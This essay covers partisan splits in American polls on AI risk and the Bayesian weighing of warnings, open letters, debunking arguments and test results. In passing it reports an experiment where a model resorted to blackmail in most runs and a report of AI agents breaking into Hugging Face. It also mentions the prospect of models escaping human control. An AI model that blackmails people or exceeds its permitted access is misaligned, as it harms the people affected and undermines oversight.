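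Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also found Democrats more worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said in the AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, Democrats were 24 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

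It is harder to say whether Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on the risk of human extinction from AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov conducted that poll for a think tank that favours caution about AI, and "could eventually" is easy to agree with. Supporters of both parties might still give the same answer today while disagreeing about how serious the danger is.

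Not every poll shows a clear partisan divide. CBS News concluded from its September 2026 survey that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". YouGov conducted both that survey and the one that found the 24-point gap, within days of each other, so the most likely explanation is that the questions differed. CBS was describing general optimism and pessimism, while the other result counted only people who called the risks very serious. The parties may differ more in their strongest answers than in milder ones.

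### Are people following their leaders?

A familiar explanation for such a divide is that people take cues from politicians they trust and react against those they don't. President Trump has opposed slowing down AI because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. By December 2025, his orders had also rolled back AI regulations, including some of President Biden's safety measures, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). His stance gives Republicans who trust him a reason to worry less about AI and Democrats who distrust him a reason to worry more.

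The timing is consistent with party cues moving opinion. The difference between the parties shifted by four points from 2023 to 2024, by ten from 2024 to 2025, when Trump returned to the White House, and by six the following year. The change was also concentrated among liberals and conservatives, which is consistent with party cues because people with strong political views tend to pay more attention to politics and so hear more of them.

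Company ratings show a similar change. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, the gap was one point.

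Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, so Republicans' warmer view of OpenAI can't simply reflect a warmer view of AI. Political associations are a plausible reason. But if Republicans were only following Trump, we might expect them to rate Anthropic clearly lower than Democrats do. Perhaps they don't because their goodwill towards the industry roughly offset their annoyance with Anthropic, or because many people had never heard of the dispute.

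Republican leaders sent mixed signals on AI. In 2025, almost every Republican senator voted against the ban on state AI laws. Trump's position has persuaded only some of his supporters, since about half of Republicans still say AI is developing too fast. Most people in both parties think the government should keep AI under human control.

The account is weaker for Democrats, because their worry grew before their leaders gave them much to follow. By June 2025 they were as worried as Republicans. That December, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, avoided taking a position on Republican efforts to block state AI laws and said the issue hadn't reached the leadership. Common Dreams reports that 56% of Democratic voters wanted him and his Senate counterpart to fight those efforts. The poll came from Demand Progress, which was campaigning against the efforts, so the exact figure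 should be treated with some caution. Still, Democratic voters seem to have taken a position on this issue before their leaders did.

Democrats could have been reacting against Trump instead, but worry also rose among independents, who have no party leader to follow. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen over two years by 11 points among independents, 10 among Democrats and 13 among liberals. However, many independents lean towards a party or dislike the president.

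About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans say their own party would handle it better. People who doubt their party's judgement on an issue are less likely to adopt its position, so party cues may influence opinion more if the parties' positions on AI become clearer.

### Values, jobs and the regulator

Republicans and Democrats could also have diverged without following their leaders, for example because they have different values. Republicans are more likely to say that economic growth and competition with countries such as China are highly important in AI policy, and Democrats are more likely to say this about environmental harm. These priorities could lead them to different conclusions about the same data centre.

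But Republicans were the more worried party by 14 points in 2021 and 2022, and a party's values rarely reverse in four years. Values can explain the change only if AI came to mean something different to people, which may have happened. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, told Axios that people were dividing over whether AI was a benefactor or a "broligarchy", meaning rule by a clique of technology billionaires. Someone who always distrusted billionaires could become more worried about AI after connecting it with them. Politicians help to make such connections, so it would be hard to separate the effect of values from the effect of party cues.

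Expectations about jobs are a more concrete explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. CBS News found that people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Young adults, whose concern has risen most, lean Democratic.

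Age probably explains only part of Democrats' ten-point rise in concern between Pew's 2023 and 2026 surveys. Concern among under-30s rose by 13 points over the same period. If a quarter of Democrats were under 30 and their concern rose by that much, they would account for about three of the ten points. The rest would have to come from older Democrats, even though concern fell nationally among people aged 50 to 64. Party could also explain part of the rise among young people, since many of them are Democrats. Comparing young Republicans with young Democrats would help separate the effects of age and party.

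The labour market is a less convincing explanation because Republicans' expectations didn't change, though employers adopt AI where Republicans work too. Democrats and Republicans do have somewhat different jobs, and in the Harris survey 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own careers or wages. But that eight-point gap is less than half the 17-point rise in Democrats' expectations about the country.

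Trust in whoever governs is the strongest alternative explanation to cue-taking. How dangerous AI is depends partly on whether somebody competent will control it, and people tend to think better of the government when their own party runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024, under Biden, to 74% in February 2026, under Trump. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%.

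Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

A Democrat could have become more worried simply because she believed the new government would regulate AI badly, even if no politician had told her that AI was dangerous. Her worry would then be unrelated to what AI can do, even if it was reasonable.

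Confidence in AI companies has also split along party lines, so trust in government doesn't explain everything. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the companies to act responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. People may have judged the companies by their closeness to the administration, by what politicians said about them, or both.

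The same election changed the government and made Trump's statements more prominent, so existing polls can't separate the effect of trust in government from that of party cues. If a future Democratic president kept warning about AI and Democrats became calmer, trust would be the better explanation. Party cues would better explain an increase in their worry.

### Politicians without a party

Researchers have also looked for political divisions behind the overall poll results. In a *Public Opinion Quarterly* study, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on AI's effects on prices, product quality and jobs. They used statistics to group people by patterns in their answers, rather than by age or income, and found four groups with different sets of beliefs. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial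 intelligence* that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education.

These beliefs already matched party preferences, so the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them. Dolan adds that voters tend to adopt the views of the leaders they have chosen. That may be true, but a single survey can't show it, since people may also choose leaders who already share their views.

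In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how politicians' words affect opinion by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 American election. They registered their plan in advance, but the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

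Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three real online petitions. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered the share who said yes.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (64% with no statement) | Willing to sign a petition (45% with no statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
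| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

The statements moved opinion in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces its power to mobilise voters, and that this may be why parties had said so little about it. That conclusion is broader than the result, because the pessimistic statement, the one most like a warning, had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the other two lowered it only slightly. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, and about 3% did.

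The statements also tended to move people away from what they already believed. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic at the start, and the warnings about job losses mostly affected optimists. Participants' political ideology made no significant difference. In Pew's surveys, by contrast, conservatives and liberals moved apart.

The likely reason is that the invented politicians had no party. Participants could judge only the arguments, so the experiment did not test how much the speaker matters. If the same warning had come from Trump or a leading Democrat, supporters of the other party might have rejected it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same statement and changing only the name attached to it. The experiment resembled American politics fairly well in October 2024, when the parties had barely taken sides, but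 it does so less well now.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, a difference had to be about five points to be distinguishable from chance, so the smaller effects could have persisted undetected. The largest effect, initially 6.7 points, had probably shrunk. Participants had read the statement once, whereas party supporters hear from their leaders all the time, which may be why Democrats' concern in Pew's surveys kept rising relative to Republicans' for three years.

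## How much AI risk warnings tell us about the technology

Almost anyone who warns or reassures the public about AI can gain from doing so. How much this weakens their claims depends on whether they would have said the same thing if the facts had been different.

### Weighing a warning

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

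Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind.

Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that a woman puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10%. She then hears a routine warning from a campaigner who enjoys publicity. He had a 90% chance of giving it if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 9, or a probability of 14%.

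Suppose she hears instead that an engineer has resigned in protest and lost a fortune by doing so. The probability of such a resignation is 50% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. The ratio is 5, so her probability that the danger is real rises from 10% to 36%. If she hears about both and the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 7.5 and her probability rises to 45%. But if the engineer resigned because the campaigner had persuaded him, 45% is too high.

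A campaigner's love of publicity weakens his warning only by making him more likely to warn when there is no danger. If he would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, a listener who put the chance of danger at 10% should stay at 10%. If he would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real but only 10% of the time when it wasn't, his warning would be nine times as likely when the danger was real, however much he enjoyed the attention. A motive can even make a report more informative. An inspector who earns a bonus for every genuine fault will look harder for faults and gains nothing by inventing them.

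A warning from someone who raises the alarm readily is weak evidence of danger, but that person's silence is quite strong evidence against it. The campaigner would stay silent 10% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, so his silence should lower her probability of danger from 10% to about 3%.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored research on the more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who knows these figures should give less weight to a company's good news and more to its bad news.

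Costly acts are less informative than they look, because they mainly show sincerity. Suppose that engineers resign in protest only if they believe AI is dangerous, and that 80% of them would believe it if it were true and 40% if it were false. The likelihood ratio of a resignation then can't exceed 2, however much money the engineer gives up. The ratio of 5 in the example therefore assumes that engineers are at least five times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real than if it is not. That seems too high, given how widely experts disagree about catastrophe. Costly acts, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026, are better evidence about things the person or company could observe.

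The rule doesn't determine where anyone should start, so people who start as far apart as the worried experts and the sceptics did in 2023 can apply it correctly and still disagree.

### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand witnesses

If ten people independently gave warnings, each with a ratio of 1.5, the woman in the example would move from 10% to about 87%. If nine of them had copied the first, she should move only to 14%. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause had more than 1,000 signatories, so how much it tells us depends heavily on how independently they formed their views.

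Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru gets no further evidence from the followers' agreement, even if the guru is usually right. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four uncritically passed on the same story.

The copying doesn't have to be slavish. Suppose a second expert adopts the first expert's view 80% of the time, whether that view is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and shows that her agreement adds nothing. The same would be true if she agreed with him only 40% of the time. Her agreement counts as extra evidence only if this condition holds:

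P(she agrees | he believes it and it is true) > P(she agrees | he believes it and it is false)

She can meet the condition by doing her own experiment, or by looking for flaws in his reasoning and finding none. Either way, she might have caught a mistake if he had made one. Goldman thinks we can often presume that scientists check one another like this to some extent, so agreement among a large number of them can count as evidence. But a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

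The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should treat experts' opinions as independent and count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. This seems true of AI safety, where people share books and forums, and it may be equally true of the field's critics.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and the rumour are unconvincing examples. Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Each person may have good reason to follow the others and ignore what she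 knows herself, so many people's choices can depend on the information of the first few.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who rely on others often check them first. Barnett discusses her objection in *Belief Dependence*, using the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is a sign that she is, which makes her answer slightly more credible.

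Barnett accepts this, but argues that it doesn't make the numbers good evidence. In his view, how much we learn from agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. We learn something from Chad's agreement with Beth if we didn't know whether he would find her reliable, but not if we already knew that he trusted her and would copy her.

People who use the same method can be expected to agree, even if they have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one woman who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", each answer is equally likely to be right, because each rests on a single method and the two methods are equally reliable. Similarly, if a hundred forecasters all extend METR's trend line to 2030, their agreement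 provides little more evidence than the trend line itself.

A surprising signature is more informative than a predictable one by Barnett's test. Hinton had recently changed his mind, so his signature on the 2023 statement about extinction was more informative than one from someone who had been warning about AI for 20 years. LeCun's signature would have been even more informative.

Open letters also leave out the people who refused to sign. A thousand signatures are strong evidence of what experts think if 1,100 experts were asked to sign, but weak evidence if 50,000 were.

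Private surveys avoid some of these problems. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth if they judge for themselves. He gives the example of a doctor who sets aside a colleague's diagnosis and gives a second opinion based only on the symptoms and test results. AI researchers who answer a survey alone may still have read the same articles, but they are closer to this doctor than people who add their names below Hinton's.

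### "They only believe it because..."

Critics of AI risk often say that the fear has social causes, so we should discount it. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. People believe that AI is dangerous because of social causes, such as ambition, funding, science fiction or the company of other believers.
2. These causes would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
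3. A belief deserves less confidence if its causes would have produced it either way.
4. Therefore, the belief that AI is dangerous deserves less confidence.

Egeland (2022) argues in *The epistemology of debunking argumentation* that debunking arguments are generally valid, meaning that their conclusions follow if their premises are true. Whether such an argument succeeds depends on the particular causal explanation it gives for a belief.

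The first premise is partly true. Grba describes how speculation about AI runs through technology-loving philosophies and social movements and fuels corporate rhetoric. Bareis and colleagues note that fears about AI were once confined to science fiction. But the history of an idea doesn't explain why a particular person holds it now. Someone may have first met the idea in a film as a child and taken it seriously only after reading test results decades later.

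The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which critics often leave unstated. Without it, the argument commits the genetic fallacy of concluding that a belief is false or unjustified merely because of its origin. Public worry about the ozone layer also had social causes, but those causes began with chemists who would have reported something different if the ozone had been intact.

Social influence is too common to discredit every belief it affects. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while people who had studied at Harvard rejected it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen, who had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction, found this disturbing. Vavova argues that discovering such an influence should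 change our minds only when it is evidence that we have made a mistake. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine has such evidence, but someone who learns only that her parents influenced her politics may or may not.

*Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) tests whether evidence supports a belief by asking whether the evidence would be just as likely if the belief were false. In one example, Carlos hears that Bob got an A and concludes that Bob is a good student, then learns that the teacher gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A even if he were a bad student, so the grade no longer supports Carlos's belief. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1. To debunk a warning about AI risk, critics would likewise have to show that it was just as likely to be made if the risk weren't real. A ratio of 1.5 would make the warning weak evidence,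 but wouldn't debunk it.

Bourget and Mendelovici also reject the idea that a belief is suspect whenever the fact it describes did not help cause it. Future events don't cause present beliefs, so this idea would discredit every belief about the future, including the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Fears of an AI catastrophe are therefore not discredited just because no such catastrophe caused them.

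They describe a girl in whom a random cosmic event planted the unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red. As an adult she sees many red Gala apples, so she now has good evidence for a belief she would have held anyway. Similarly, someone who first feared AI because her friends did may have acquired better reasons since. Critics who explain her original fear still have to answer those reasons.

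The third premise is sound, but it supports less than critics often claim. Losing a reason to believe something isn't a reason to think it false. If the woman in the earlier example learns that the campaigner would have warned her whatever the facts, she should go back from 14% to 10%, not to zero. Often she won't be sure what he would have done. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in such "gray cases" learning about an irrelevant influence is a reason to investigate further rather than to give up the belief.

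The same argument works against people who confidently dismiss the danger. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who studies the arguments and sincerely concludes that income tax is theft. The conclusion suits him so well that his interests have probably influenced his reasoning, even if he doesn't notice. An investor in AI who concludes that AI is safe is in a similar position, as is a safety researcher who concludes that the world urgently needs more safety research.

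Critics have questioned the motives or expertise of both people who warn about AI risk and people who dismiss the warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes the causes of scepticism and the culture that supports it, and argues that most AI experts are not experts on safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put emergency exits. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial for suggesting that talk of extinction was "a magician's sleight of hand" that helped technology companies, and points out that people who dismiss a warning may also have interests at stake. *The Archimedean Urge* records that philosophers have used such arguments against both belief in God and its rival, naturalism.

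If both sides' views have social causes, we have to estimate how far each side's views depend on the facts, or else examine the arguments themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Marc Andreessen's dismissal of existential risk down into premises. One is that the fear contradicts itself, because it requires an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug could derail it. We can see that this premise is weak without knowing anything about Andreessen's investments, because a bug can give a system the wrong goal and still leave it very skilled at pursuing that goal.

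*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies the same method to three common objections, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Even if that claim were true, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it wouldn't be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

### When the results are public

Testimony is most useful when we can't observe what it describes. Barnett describes a student named Dawn who asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. Dawn may be more reliable than any of her friends, but her answer gives no further evidence to someone who has already seen theirs. In statistical terms, the friends' answers "screen off" Dawn's, because once we know them, she is equally likely to give her answer whether it is right or wrong.

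Test results and incident reports can reduce how much we learn from warnings in the same way. Before METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, an expert's alarm about the break-in was some evidence of what the agents had done. Someone who has read the report learns much less from that alarm, and almost nothing from a hundred commentators whose only source is the same report.

Screening off is rarely complete, though. A commentator may know about tests that a company hasn't published, or may understand the report better than other readers. Many statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't check them. Laypeople may have to judge two experts by how they argue, for example by noticing that only one answers every objection. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply may show only that someone is good at debating.

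Public test results also reduce the need for expert opinion more on questions of capability than on questions of danger. A good test shows whether a model can find security flaws. But it is only one step in an argument that the model's successors will escape human control, and a reader may still need an expert to tell her whether the other steps hold.

Direct evidence can come from interested parties too. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the model passes a lax test, one that 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones pass, that estimate should fall only to about 9%. If it passes a strict test, one that 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass, the estimate should fall to about 1%. When a press release reports only the pass, readers can't tell which kind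 of test it was.

Frightening results need the same scrutiny. In Anthropic's experiment, a model with no legitimate option left resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. This shows what a model may do in that situation, but the rate doesn't measure how often it would blackmail anyone in an office.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a company to make its product look good, but they may depend on that company for access. They would also have less work if nobody thought AI needed testing. A result is more credible when it has several sources whose interests conflict. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down the break-in and Hugging Face had none, so their agreement on the main facts is stronger evidence than either company's account alone.

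### When weak evidence is enough to act

A warning with a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but it may still matter for policy. Price, a philosopher who previously held senior posts at two Cambridge centres that study existential risk and AI, proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency departments likewise examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

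Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The day before, engineers argued for hours that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

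Price acknowledges that those engineers knew far more about the seals than anyone knows about future AI. But he argues that the burden of proof is still unequal, because wrongly ignoring a danger to eight billion people would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. He suggests the airline safety record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, it makes no difference whether a warning raises someone's estimate of the risk from 10% to 14%, because both figures are far above the limit.

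The difference can matter when we choose a particular precaution. Suppose a precaution would remove a fifth of the danger and cost 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, so someone who puts that probability at 10% should support it without any warning. If it cost 2.5%, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the routine warning would be just enough to justify it for that person.

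Price's principle isn't enough to decide which precautions to take. People can imagine countless disasters but can't spend heavily on preventing all of them, and some precautions carry large risks of their own, for example by giving a few companies or a government control over AI. The principle works best for cheap measures that would be useful whichever of many views of the danger is right, such as outside testing and compulsory incident reports. These measures would also produce better evidence than more warnings could.

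### A ranking of the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from most informative (1) to least informative (6). "Danger" here means the risk of a catastrophe or of losing control of AI. The ranks are judgements about typical cases, so a bad evaluation can be less informative than a good forecast.

| Evidence | What it reveals about capability | What it reveals about danger |
|---|---|---|
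| Independent evaluations | 1: measure it directly, but only on the chosen tasks | 2: show how a system behaves in conditions that may differ from real use |
| Incident reports | 2: prove that a system can do something, but not how reliably | 1: show what happens when safeguards fail, but also reflect how good those safeguards were |
| Forecasts | 3: useful when experts revise their dates after new results | 4: mostly show which camp the expert belongs to |
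| Costly acts | 4: may reflect knowledge of unreleased models | 3: show that a fear is sincere, but not that it is correct |
| Open letters | 5: add little to published results | 5: contain far fewer independent opinions than names |
| Polls | 6: mostly repeat what people have heard | 6: mostly repeat what people have heard |

Incident reports are the best evidence of danger because nobody designed the incidents to produce a striking result. But companies may hide incidents, so a year with few reports is reassuring only if companies are required to report them. Also, no incident short of a catastrophe can show by itself that extinction is likely.

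Forecasts are better evidence about AI's capabilities than about its dangers because capability forecasts become easy to check with time. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Only specialists can assess the prediction now, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. People who forecast AI test results can build a record that outsiders can judge in the same way, which those who forecast catastrophe can't do.

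Polls rank last because most respondents got their views from one of the other five sources, usually through several intermediaries. They would rank higher if pollsters asked more often about things people had seen for themselves. For example, a yearly survey of how much paid work translators had lost to AI would provide evidence about capability that no open letter could.
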